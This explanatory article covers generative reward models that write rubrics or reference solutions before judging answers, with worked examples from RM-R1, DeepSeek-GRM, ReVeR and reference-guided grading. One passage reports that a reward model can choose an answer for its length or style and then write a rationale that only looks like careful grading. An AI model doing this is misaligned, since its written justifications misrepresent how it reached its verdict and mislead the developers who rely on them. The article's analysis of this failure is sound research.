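# Reward models that write their own rubrics and reference solutions before judging

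## What is a reward model, and why have it write something before it scores?

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that rates a language model's answers so that developers can train that model or choose among its answers. Language models first learn from large bodies of text. A later stage, called post-training, requires a signal of which answers are good. A few lines of code can check the answer to a sum, but they can't check the quality of a condolence letter, and paying people to grade every answer in a training run would cost far too much. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to grade the rest. The model trained on those grades is called the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions using reward models to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, where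 a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. The label may come from a person, an automatic correctness check or another language model. Preference pairs are also used to test reward models. A model's preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the answer labelled better, and random guessing would get 50%.

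### Scalar, generative and prompted judges

The standard design outputs a number and nothing else. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a score, *r*. They fit the scores to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

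$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the chosen answer is preferred, and a lead of three means 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probability unchanged. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The resulting scalar reward model is quick to run, but the user can't tell from a score of 1.7 what was good or bad about the answer.

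A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It writes about the answers it is judging, and software extracts the verdict, a score or a choice, from that text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a "semi-scalar" hybrid that writes a critique and outputs a separate number.

A judge model is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate, usually with no training for the task. The best-known prompt of this kind, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, includes instructions to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly and end with a verdict of A, B or tie. It also includes an instruction not to favour an answer for its length or position. A judge model and a generative reward model may well start as the same network, but here the reward model is the one that developers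 have trained to judge.

### One answer at a time, or two

In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers side by side and picks one. In pointwise judging, it gives each answer its own score. Two pointwise scores always yield a comparison or a tie, but a pairwise choice can't be converted back into scores, because A could beat B when both are good or both are bad. Pairwise judging can also take more computation, since comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, while pointwise judging needs only eight scores.

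Pairwise judges also have order bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judge models compare answers on single qualities, and left two models out of the main agreement figures because those two had severe order bias. The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, do this and average the outcomes, so an answer that wins from only one position gets half a point.

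A strictly pointwise judge avoids the problem. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge sees only the prompt, one answer and the rubric, so neither the rival answers nor their order can affect the reward. Liu and colleagues use "pointwise" more loosely, applying it to their model because it gives each answer its own whole number from 1 to 10, even though it can read several answers together.

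A reward model's score can come from a grade it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to words. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) let the model think about an answer, ask it whether the answer is good, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar method for one criterion at a time, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

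### A rubric or a solution first

Some generative reward models write an intermediate product before they evaluate anything. It takes two main forms.

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one particular prompt, sometimes with weights. Suppose a user writes: "My father died seven months ago and my friends think I should be over it. Is something wrong with me?" A reward model might write:

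- treats the grief as normal and sets no deadline for it (weight 0.5)
- suggests a concrete source of support (weight 0.3)
- does not diagnose the writer (weight 0.2)

Answer A is warm and undemanding but suggests nothing. Answer B recommends a bereavement counsellor, after remarking that seven months is rather long. Each criterion an answer meets earns one point, multiplied by that criterion's weight, so A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this weighted sum as the basic form of a rubric reward. If the first two weights were swapped, B would win by 0.7 to 0.5, even though the verdict on each criterion would be the same.

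The other form is a reference solution. Suppose the prompt asks for the price of a £150 coat after a 20% discount and then a further 10% off the reduced price. The reward model first calculates 150 × 0.8 = 120, then 120 × 0.9 = 108. Answer A is fluent, but it adds the discounts to make 30% and gives £105. Answer B gives £108. The reward model can easily choose B by comparing both answers with its solution. But if it adds the discounts in its own solution, it will prefer Answer A.

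A rubric can also contain parts of a reference solution. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that their trained rubric writer put expected intermediate values in its criteria, so a much smaller judge only had to check for a match.

### The process as a formula

Write *z* for the rubric or solution, *e* for the written evaluation and *v* for the verdict. For a prompt *x* and two answers *y_a* and *y_b*, the whole output has the probability

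$$p(z,e,v\mid x,y_a,y_b)=p(z\mid x,y_a,y_b)\;p(e\mid x,y_a,y_b,z)\;p(v\mid x,y_a,y_b,z,e)$$

The model writes *z* from the input, evaluates the answers with *z* in view, and then gives its verdict. One model can do all of this in a single output, or one model can write *z* and another can use it to judge the answers. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model, with a solution as *z*.

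Designs differ in what the model that writes *z* receives as input. In Xu and colleagues' system, the rubric depends only on the prompt, so the first factor simplifies to *p*(*z* | *x*). Liu and colleagues' model reads the answers before it writes the rubric. Such a rubric can focus on the points where the answers differ, but it can also be built around an answer the model already favours.

Preference pairs contain labels for *v* but not for *z* or *e*. Statisticians call unrecorded steps like these latent variables. The overall probability of a verdict is a sum over every rubric or solution the model might have written. In practice, a model that judges the same pair twice can write two different rubrics and reach two different verdicts.

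Developers teach a model to write *z* in two main ways. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate text written by a stronger teacher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually with the GRPO algorithm, has the model write many evaluations and reinforces those that pass an automatic check. Here, the check is whether the verdict matches the preference label.

The formula is only the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any text that comes in this order, whether or not *v* depends on *z*. A model could write a thoughtful rubric and then pick the longer answer without using the rubric.

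### Why the extra step might help

Researchers offer several reasons for the extra step. They are best read as hypotheses.

One reason is that criteria differ from prompt to prompt. Sympathy matters to the grieving user and hardly at all to the coat buyer, and a scalar model has to learn all these differences in its weights. The study by Cao and colleagues gives some indirect support for this. They had judge models compare pairs of answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and also choose an overall winner. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of single qualities. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how much each quality should count, which a weighted rubric is supposed to settle.

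Whether a rubric does settle it is less clear. In the same study, the researchers gave four judges a rubric of six criteria. For three of the judges, this worked less well than fitting numerical weights to their existing verdicts on those criteria, and for the fourth the two methods worked about equally well. But each dataset had a fixed rubric that the judges had not written, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that writes a new rubric for every prompt.

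Another hypothesis is that a model cannot reliably judge correctness without solving the problem. Agreement among judges looks much weaker here. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66.0% of the time, and on which was more factually accurate 64.2% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Sun and colleagues found that models that solve problems better also judge them better. When the researchers put the true answer into the prompt, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for all the models they tried. A solution the model writes itself will sometimes be wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain in that case.

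People can also read the text. A developer who sees the criterion "sets no deadline for the grief" can object to it, change its weight or notice that the model misapplied it. Li and colleagues add that because the rubric is separate from the judge, a rubric writer trained with one judge can work with another, and a small judge can apply criteria that it could not have devised.

The argument from readability assumes that the text affects the verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. The paper divides a sound evaluation into three decisions: which criteria matter, which answer does better on each, and how to combine the results. Training that rewards only the final choice leaves the first two unchecked. A model can then pick an answer for its length or style, mark it as better on every criterion, and still get the full reward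 whenever the pick matches the label. This post-hoc rationalisation may look exactly like careful grading to a reader.

Because a generative reward model writes text, it can also be sampled repeatedly, producing several rubrics for the same answer and pooling the verdicts, whereas a scalar model would return the same score each time. Liu and colleagues built their method largely around this. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation in a step that already takes longer than outputting one number.

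### History

In 2022, Constitutional AI guided AI feedback with a fixed set of hand-written principles, which it used for all prompts. In 2023, MT-Bench popularised prompting a language model to act as a judge. The generative verifiers of 2024 treated reward modelling as ordinary next-word prediction, so the model could reason before its verdict and researchers could take a majority vote over several written rationales. Other reward models that year wrote a critique before scoring. In 2025, researchers began to train the whole sequence, from the model's writing to its verdict, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-GRM (Liu et al.) writes its own principles before its critiques, and *RM-R1* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) describes a model that writes a rubric for chat prompts and a solution for reasoning problems.

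### The benchmarks

Five general benchmarks supply many of the accuracy figures in this field.

*RewardBench* (2024) consists of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Leading models now score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five domains, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. When the benchmark was released, models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

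RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it as a test of whether a reward model detects subtle changes in content and resists style bias. A model that favors long, well-formatted answers scores poorly on it.

RMB is the broadest, with 49 real-world scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. It includes both pairwise tests and tests in which the reward model must pick the best of several answers.

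*JudgeBench* (2024) collects difficult pairs of responses in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labeled by which response is objectively correct rather than which one people prefer. When it appeared, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

All five grade only the verdict, so a model that reaches the right choice through a useless rubric still gets full marks. Examining the rubric itself requires a different kind of test, such as RubricBench.

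## How does a reward model write and use its own rubric?

Developers prompt a language model to write criteria before judging, then train it on the results. Chen and colleagues published the full prompt they use for RM-R1, and they call the procedure Chain-of-Rubrics.

### Inside the Chain-of-Rubrics prompt

The model receives a user's question and two answers, from Chatbot A and Chatbot B. It first sorts the question into one of two types. "Reasoning" covers mathematics, coding, and tasks that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers open-ended or factual conversation, stylistic rewrites, safety questions and general requests for help. If the model picks reasoning, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its solution. If it picks chat, it follows these steps:

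1. It writes criteria suited to the question and gives each one a weight.
2. It explains why it chose those criteria and weights.
3. It compares the two answers on the criteria, quoting or summarising passages from each.
4. It names the better answer, A or B.

The model puts each part between labelled tags. Software extracts the letter at the end and ignores the rest, so the rubric can affect the reward only through that letter. A human reader can use the quotations to check that Chatbot A wrote what the evaluation attributes to it, but an accurate quotation doesn't guarantee that the model drew the right conclusion from the passage.

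The prompt does not require the model to score each answer on each criterion, multiply the scores by the weights and add them up. A weight of 40% therefore indicates how much emphasis a criterion should get, but no calculation ensures that it counts for 40% of the judgment.

The two types also overlap. A question about a disease counts as chat because it is factual conversation, and as reasoning because it requires domain knowledge. The choice matters because the model writes criteria for a good answer under "chat" but has to produce its own answer under "reasoning."

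Only three of the six RM-R1 models use this prompt. The other three started as reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and take no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message). Chen and colleagues give them only a short request to judge impartially and end with A or B. These models may still write down criteria, but they aren't instructed to, so their scores are weak evidence about Chain-of-Rubrics.

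### Two rubrics for one medical question

The paper's main worked example is the request "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Chatbot A gives a bare list of eleven symptoms, including jaundice, vision loss and "painful red or yellow skin lesions". Chatbot B, the correct choice, lists seven symptoms, explains each one, and adds a short introduction and advice to consult a healthcare provider.

Chen and colleagues gave this pair to two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter language model. Both learned by reinforcement learning, but RM-R1 had first imitated evaluations by stronger models, while the "cold-start" model had not. Both classified the question as chat, and they wrote these rubrics:

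| Criterion | Cold-start model | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | none | 40% |
| Relevance | 40% | none |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 30% |
| Clarity and organisation | 30% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | none | 10% |
| **Verdict** | **A** | **B** |

The cold-start rubric has no criterion that penalizes false symptoms. A long list of symptoms looks relevant and comprehensive even if its entries are wrong. The cold-start model treated A's wide range of symptoms as a strength and B's explanation of the disease as possibly unnecessary.

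RM-R1 put accuracy at the top of its rubric, then checked the entries. It judged that the skin lesions and vision loss in A's list "are not typical of sickle-cell disease", and it preferred B's shorter list as more representative. Chen and colleagues say the model correctly identified these inaccuracies, but cite no medical reference. Calling vision loss atypical is debatable, since the disease can damage the retina. An accuracy criterion can prompt a model to look for errors, but recognising them still requires medical knowledge.

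The example is weaker evidence about weights, because RM-R1 judged B better on all four of its criteria, so no set of weights could have changed the result. If the rubric made the difference here, it did so by including accuracy at all, and a weight of 10% would have produced the same result as 40%.

The two models chose different criteria, and they also applied a shared criterion, clarity, differently. The cold-start model called A's list clear and B's answer less organised, whereas RM-R1 wrote that A's list lacked context and B's answer was more readable. A single example can't show which difference produced the verdict, or whether each model's verdict was already determined before it wrote about clarity.

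### Scores from 1 to 10

DeepSeek-GRM, the model by Liu and colleagues, gives each answer its own score, whereas RM-R1 only chooses between answers. Its prompt supplies four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and describes what earns 9–10 points, 6–8 points and so on for each. In a single output, the model then writes further question-specific criteria with their weights, an analysis of the answers, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Liu and colleagues call the criteria "principles" and the analysis a "critique".

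In one of their examples, a student wanted a review of behavioural neuroscience explained through analogies and metaphors. The model's rubric gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the subject, 20% to clarity and 20% to engagement. The model scored the two answers 8 and 9, a ranking that matched the preference label. A scalar reward model that the researchers trained for comparison chose the other answer.

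Numerical scores can be added across repeated evaluations. Liu and colleagues show this with two programs for generating a number sequence, only one of which is correct. In three evaluations, the incorrect program scored 8, 5 and 7, and the correct one scored 8, 9 and 10. The first evaluation was a tie because the model mistook a correct line of code for an error, but the correct program still had the higher total, 27 to 20.

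As with RM-R1, no formula connects the weights to the final score, and one of the published failures shows how far apart they can drift. A user had complained that the cryptocurrency prices in a table were out of date. Answer 1 admitted that it had no live data and explained how to look prices up. Answer 2 supplied "updated" prices. The model's rubric and analysis came to this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answers credited in the analysis |
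|---|---|---|
| Accurate live prices | 30% | 2 |
| Guidance on analysis | 20% | 1 |
| Updated table | 15% | 2 |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | 1 |
| Warning about risk | 10% | both |
| Recommended resources | 10% | both |

If each credited criterion earns its full weight, Answer 1 gets 55% and Answer 2 gets 65%. Yet the model scored them 7 and 5. The benchmark's label favours Answer 2, so adding up the model's own rubric weights would have matched the label, but its overall scores did not. The label is questionable, though, because a chatbot without live data may well have invented the prices.

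Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the model's inability to check live prices, and say the weights it gave its criteria may also be unbalanced. They also examined ten errors from each benchmark by hand. In most cases the model had written suitable criteria, but the weights it assigned sometimes led to the wrong result.

EvalPlanner, which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes an evaluation plan in free text, carries out the plan on the two answers, and then gives its verdict. The plan is looser than a rubric because it doesn't have to list criteria or assign weights. For a programming question, it could be a series of checks, such as tracing each program by hand on a small input. This suits tasks where the order of the checks matters, but a free-form plan has no separate criteria for software to score and add up.

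### ReVeR: rules, principles and programs

ReVeR, the system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, relies much less on the judge's overall impression. It uses two 4-billion-parameter models, a generator that writes the rubric and a judge that applies it.

The generator sees only the user's prompt. It first reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, and how an answer might fail while looking relevant. It then writes the rubric, under instructions to keep a criterion only if it:

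- follows from the prompt or the type of task
- could be met by good answers that differ in substance
- would still be useful for answers nobody has written yet
- captures a real way to succeed or fail
- doesn't repeat another criterion.

The generator labels each criterion as a hard rule or a principle. A hard rule is an explicit requirement that an answer must meet, such as "exactly three paragraphs". A principle is a quality that answers have in varying degrees, such as coherence. If the user writes "maybe include some examples", the generator must not turn the suggestion into a hard rule. It must also define vague words in observable terms. Instead of "a professional tone", it might specify an analytical tone without exclamation marks or the word "I". In ReVeR's training data, a rubric has 4.9 criteria on average, and 56% of them are hard rules.

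The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and one answer. It scores the answer 0 or 1 on each hard rule, and gives it a whole number from 0 to 100 on each principle. If it can't find enough evidence that the answer meets a hard rule, it must give 0 for that rule.

The judge can write and run a short Python program to check anything a computer can verify exactly, such as word counts, capital letters, forbidden terms and arithmetic. It assesses relevance and tone by reading the answer. It can run up to three programs per answer, each for at most three seconds, and should combine its checks into one program where possible. The extra runs let it fix programs that fail. In the training data, where each evaluation allowed only one run, 29% of the programs crashed or timed out.

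Ordinary code then combines the scores. Write *h* for the number of hard rules that the answer meets, and *m* for its average score on the principles (0 if the rubric has none):

$$S=h+\frac{m}{101}$$

Perfect principle scores add only 100/101, or about 0.99, which is less than meeting one hard rule adds. An answer that meets more hard rules therefore always ranks higher, and the principle scores only affect the order of answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

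### Counting the letter p

One prompt in the paper asks for a recommendation of a college with open enrolment and regional accreditation. The answer must avoid the words "DuPage" and "Dade" and must contain the letter p at least 15 times. Both candidate answers ask about the user's preferences and name no college. The expert label marks Answer A as better.

| ReVeR's criterion | Type | Answer A | Answer B |
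|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific college that meets both conditions | hard rule | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids "DuPage" and "Dade" | hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Contains at least 15 lowercase p's | hard rule | 1 | 0 |
| Any claims about the college's status are accurate | hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Reads as a coherent recommendation | principle | 10 | 0 |

The judge's program counted 16 p's in Answer A and 13 in Answer B. With only one principle, the formula gives

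$$S_A=0+1+1+1+\frac{10}{101}\approx 3.10,\qquad S_B=0+1+0+1+\frac{0}{101}=2.00$$

ReVeR preferred A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, the system by Xu and colleagues, also found the right criterion and had almost the same letter rule in its rubric, but it chose B every time, in three repeats with each answer order. In one order, its judge found that only B met the letter requirement. In the other, it found that both answers failed but B came closer. Unlike ReVeR, Rubric-ARM had no reliable way to check the rule, because its judge can only read the answers and cannot run programs. Language models are poor at counting letters by reading because they process text in chunks that often span several letters.

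In ReVeR's scoring, both answers earned a point for accurate claims about a college that neither of them named. This doesn't affect the comparison, but it inflates each answer's individual score. An answer that ignored the user's question scored 3.10 out of a possible 4.99 under this rubric.

### What each design choice costs

These systems differ in four main ways:

| System | Rubric based on | Models | Judging | How the criteria combine |
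|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | prompt and both answers | one | pairwise | the model decides |
| DeepSeek-GRM | prompt and all answers | one | a score for each answer, read together | the model decides |
| Rubric-ARM | prompt only | two | pairwise | the judge decides |
| ReVeR | prompt only | two | pointwise | fixed formula |

A reward model can write its rubric from the prompt alone or from the prompt and the answers. Reading the answers lets it focus on how they differ, but it may then leave out a requirement that none of them meets. In the college example, neither answer named a college, so a rubric based on their differences might not include that requirement. The omission doesn't affect the choice between those two answers, but the same rubric would give no credit to a third answer for naming a college. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* also argues that a generator can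 learn to make such omissions in training. Rubric-ARM's generator is given only the prompt when in use, but it was trained on rubrics that another model wrote by comparing good and bad answers.

A generator that sees only the prompt may misread the task, with nothing to correct it. One user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings." Rubric-ARM's generator took 120,000 to be an annual amount and wrote a hard rule that the answer must multiply it by the number of years. Answer A asked for the missing interest rate. Answer B assumed 3% a year and gave $336,960.71, although the correct figure on that assumption is $291,271.50. Rubric-ARM's judge noted that neither answer did the multiplication and chose B because it at least supplied a number. ReVeR's generator, which also saw only the prompt, accepted either a request for the missing details or a clearly stated assumption, and it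 required any arithmetic to be correct. ReVeR chose A, the answer that the experts preferred. Rubric-ARM's generator might have avoided its mistake if it had seen that both answers discussed interest rates.

A single model that writes the rubric and judges the answers is simpler to run, and it can interpret its criteria using everything it has just written. A separate rubric generator means training and running a second model, and the judge has to apply the criteria without access to the reasoning behind them. But developers can generate each rubric once, store it and use it for any number of answers. In ReVeR's training data, the median rubric took about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the reasoning before it, and the median evaluation took about 3,100. At those lengths, scoring eight answers with one shared rubric would take about 26,800 tokens, compared with 40,800 if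 the model wrote a new rubric for each answer. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar separation of rubric writing and judging to make DeepSeek-GRM more efficient.

A pairwise judge can weigh small differences between answers directly, but training a policy usually requires a score for each answer. Xu and colleagues get this score by having the policy write an extra baseline answer, which their judge compares with every other answer in both orders. Eight answers therefore take sixteen comparisons, while a pointwise judge would need eight evaluations. The averaged reward can only be 0, ½ or 1, so two answers that beat the baseline in both orders get the same reward even if one is far better.

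Pointwise judges have trouble separating answers of similar quality. In tests on preference pairs, the two answers ReVeR was comparing met the same number of hard rules 41–42% of the time, so the decision depended on the principles. The average principle score favoured the better answer in only 58–59% of those cases, where chance would give 50%. DeepSeek-GRM sits between the two approaches, and reading many answers together doesn't seem to distort its judgment much. Its accuracy on RMB's best-of-several tests changed by half a point or less when it read all the answers at once instead of two at a time.

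A weighted sum can favor an answer that breaks a hard rule, while ReVeR's formula gives hard rules strict priority. Suppose a rubric has three hard rules and two principles. Answer X meets all three rules but scores 10 on each principle, and answer Y breaks one rule but scores 90 on each principle. If all five criteria have equal weight and a principle score of 100 counts as one point, X gets 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and Y gets 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, so Y wins. ReVeR's formula gives X 3.10 and Y 2.89, so X wins.

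A weighted sum allows good writing to make up for a broken requirement. Strict priority prevents this, which makes sense when the user has set a firm limit. But it also means that if the generator wrongly labels a preference as a hard rule, or the judge misreads a hard rule, quality elsewhere can't make up for the lost point. ReVeR's formula also treats all hard rules as equally important. In the college example, Answer B lost one point for being two p's short and one for failing to recommend a college.

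## When does solving the problem first help a model to judge?

The question about the coat has one correct answer, and a criterion such as "calculates the discount correctly" doesn't much help a judge that can't do the calculation. For prompts like this, RM-R1 uses the reasoning branch of Chain-of-Rubrics. Chen and colleagues reason that correctness usually matters most in such cases, so the model skips the rubric and solves the problem.

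The reward model works through the question and writes its final answer between solution tags. Using its own solution as a reference, it then evaluates both chatbots' answers for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning, and picks A or B.

During training, the reward is 1 if the letter matches the preference label and −1 if it doesn't. Nothing checks the solution, so in the coat example, a model that calculates £96 but still picks B, the correct answer, gets the same reward as one that calculates £108. The candidate answers can also influence the solution, because both are already in the prompt when the model starts on the problem.

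### Reference-guided grading

The answers a model is judging can mislead it, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 judge two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions, showing the answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders. They counted a failure when GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| How GPT-4 judged | Failures |
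|---|---|
| Default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solves the problem first, in the same prompt | 6 of 20 |
| Solves it separately, then sees its solution as a reference | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to problems that it could solve when it saw the problem alone. Even when told to solve the problem before grading, it often repeated mistakes from the answers it was grading. Zheng and colleagues therefore had it write a solution without seeing those answers, then added that solution to the judging prompt. They called this reference-guided grading.

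RM-R1's reasoning branch resembles the middle row of the table. The fall from 14 failures to 6 is large even for such a small test, but the fall from 6 to 3 could easily be chance. Solving the problem separately is a sensible precaution, and the same solution can be used to judge any number of answers. But twenty judgments are too few to show how much it helps.

Judges can also learn during training to solve the problem first. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The trained judges outlined criteria, wrote reference answers, compared the candidate answers with them and re-checked their conclusions. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute the better judgments to these steps.

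Their evidence for the reference answer itself is indirect, because their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They compared a prompt that asks the 8-billion-parameter judge to think with one that asks it to plan the evaluation first. Each prompt did better on some of the six tests, and the results never differed by more than 2.3 points.

The gains on PPE, a benchmark that tests correctness and human preference separately, are more suggestive. Training raised the larger judge's accuracy by 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on preference. Within the correctness tests, accuracy rose by 12.9 points on competition maths and 4.7 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. We would expect this if solving a problem first helps the judge when the problem is within its ability. But 5,000 of the 22,000 training pairs came from competition maths, so practice could also explain the larger gain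 there. The smaller judge also improved almost equally on correctness (4.5 points) and preference (3.9).

### When a wrong solution does harm

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the benefit should depend on. One of two answers is correct. The judge solves the problem correctly with probability *s*, and then picks the correct answer. When its solution is wrong, it agrees with the wrong candidate with probability *m*, and the judge picks that candidate. Otherwise the solution matches neither answer and the judge guesses. Its accuracy is

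$$s+\frac{(1-s)(1-m)}{2}$$

With *s* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.3, accuracy is 0.87. With *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, it is 0.335, which is worse than a coin toss. The formula gives an accuracy above 0.5 only when *s* is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*), which is about 0.23 for *m* = 0.3 and 0.47 for *m* = 0.9.

Beating a coin flip is a low standard, though. If the judge would be right 70% of the time without solving the problem, solving first helps only if the judge solves more than 54% of problems correctly when *m* = 0.3, or more than 68% when *m* = 0.9.

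The value of *m* depends on the model that wrote the answers as well as on the judge. Many models might make the mistake of adding the two discounts, so a judge that makes it will often reach the same wrong answer as one of the candidates. A random slip in multiplication will rarely produce such a match. A reward model that started as the same network as the policy is likely to share many of its systematic errors, which would raise *m*.

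The formula doesn't account for judges that start with a wrong solution but recognise their error when they read a correct answer, or for judges that have the right solution but still grade badly.

### Can a model grade what it cannot solve?

Experiments with experts suggest that solving the problem first often can't help a model to judge. For *No Free Labels* (2025), by Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, financial professionals wrote 160 hard questions with long-form answers. They then graded 1,200 model responses to those questions and to a difficult part of MT-Bench. Without a correct reference, judge models agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer themselves.

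The judges probably struggled with these questions mainly because they lacked knowledge, rather than because the questions were hard to grade. Giving the judges expert-written references removed most of the problem, and a reference adds knowledge without making the question any easier.

*JudgeBench* compares each model's accuracy when it solves the benchmark's problems with its accuracy when it judges pairs of answers to them, with these results in per cent:

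| Model | Solves all | Judges all | Solves maths | Judges maths | Solves code | Judges code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The overall figures for judging and solving are close, but maths and code gave opposite results. Every model was better at judging maths than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. This is probably because a maths solution ends in a value that the judge can easily compare with its own. Two correct programs may share hardly any lines, so a judge that has written a working program still has to trace the one it is judging.

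All the judges in that table were prompted to write a reference answer first. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with this prompt and 50.9% with a plain one. Its maths score was nine points higher with the reference prompt, but it got one fewer of the 42 code questions right. The reference prompt also includes an instruction to analyse both answers, while the plain prompt only requires a choice, so the overall gain can't all be attributed to the reference.

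Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested eleven judge models that graded one answer at a time. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to judge much better on questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, its F1 score as a judge was 88.8 on those questions and 32.7 on the rest. F1 combines the share of correct answers that a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right.

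Much of that gap comes from the answers being judged. The judges tended to call every answer correct, and the answers usually were correct on questions the judges could solve. When Lin and colleagues held the correctness of the answer constant, the correlation between solving and judging was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never exceeded 0.5.

Lin and colleagues then showed each judge its own earlier solution as a reference. The correlation between solving a problem correctly and judging answers to it correctly rose by about 0.35 on average. This doesn't necessarily mean the judges became more accurate, because right solutions led to right verdicts more often but wrong solutions also led to wrong verdicts more often. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly. They expect this threshold to differ on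 other datasets.

There is evidence on the other side in *Hard2Verify* (2025), where three models checked their own solutions to frontier maths problems step by step. All three labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Even for a checker that approved every step, the two shares would be equal. The models therefore caught some of their own errors, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

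*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that judges recognise correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but don't predictably get better at rejecting wrong ones. Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to detect. If the same holds during training, a fixed reward model will have more trouble detecting its policy's remaining mistakes as the policy improves.

A judge that knows the right answer can still give the wrong mark. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judge models marked real students' maths. The best of them, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was at least two points away from the expert mark on 26.3% of answers, and GPT-5.2 was that far off on 41.1%. In the worst disagreements, the most common fault was giving partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. A judge can use a correct solution to see that a student went wrong, but it needs a rubric to decide how many marks to deduct.

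### Shared errors and wrong references

*JudgeBench* offers a rough test of whether judges share errors with the models whose answers they judge. In its main set, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer in each pair. A second set pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers in the same way. Claude judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of its own pairs correctly and 53.9% of Claude's.

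Claude led by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed by 9.1 on its own, so each model did relatively worse on the pairs it had written. The cause could be a higher *m*, since a judge may find its own mistakes convincing. It could equally be a lower *s*, because the researchers kept only questions that the model that wrote the pairs sometimes got wrong. A score of 44.8% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, since the benchmark counts a verdict as wrong if it changes with the order of the answers.

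Something similar happens with code. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), language models judged whether test cases for programming problems were correct. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was up to 90% accurate on official test cases. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their errors were incorrect test cases that they accepted.

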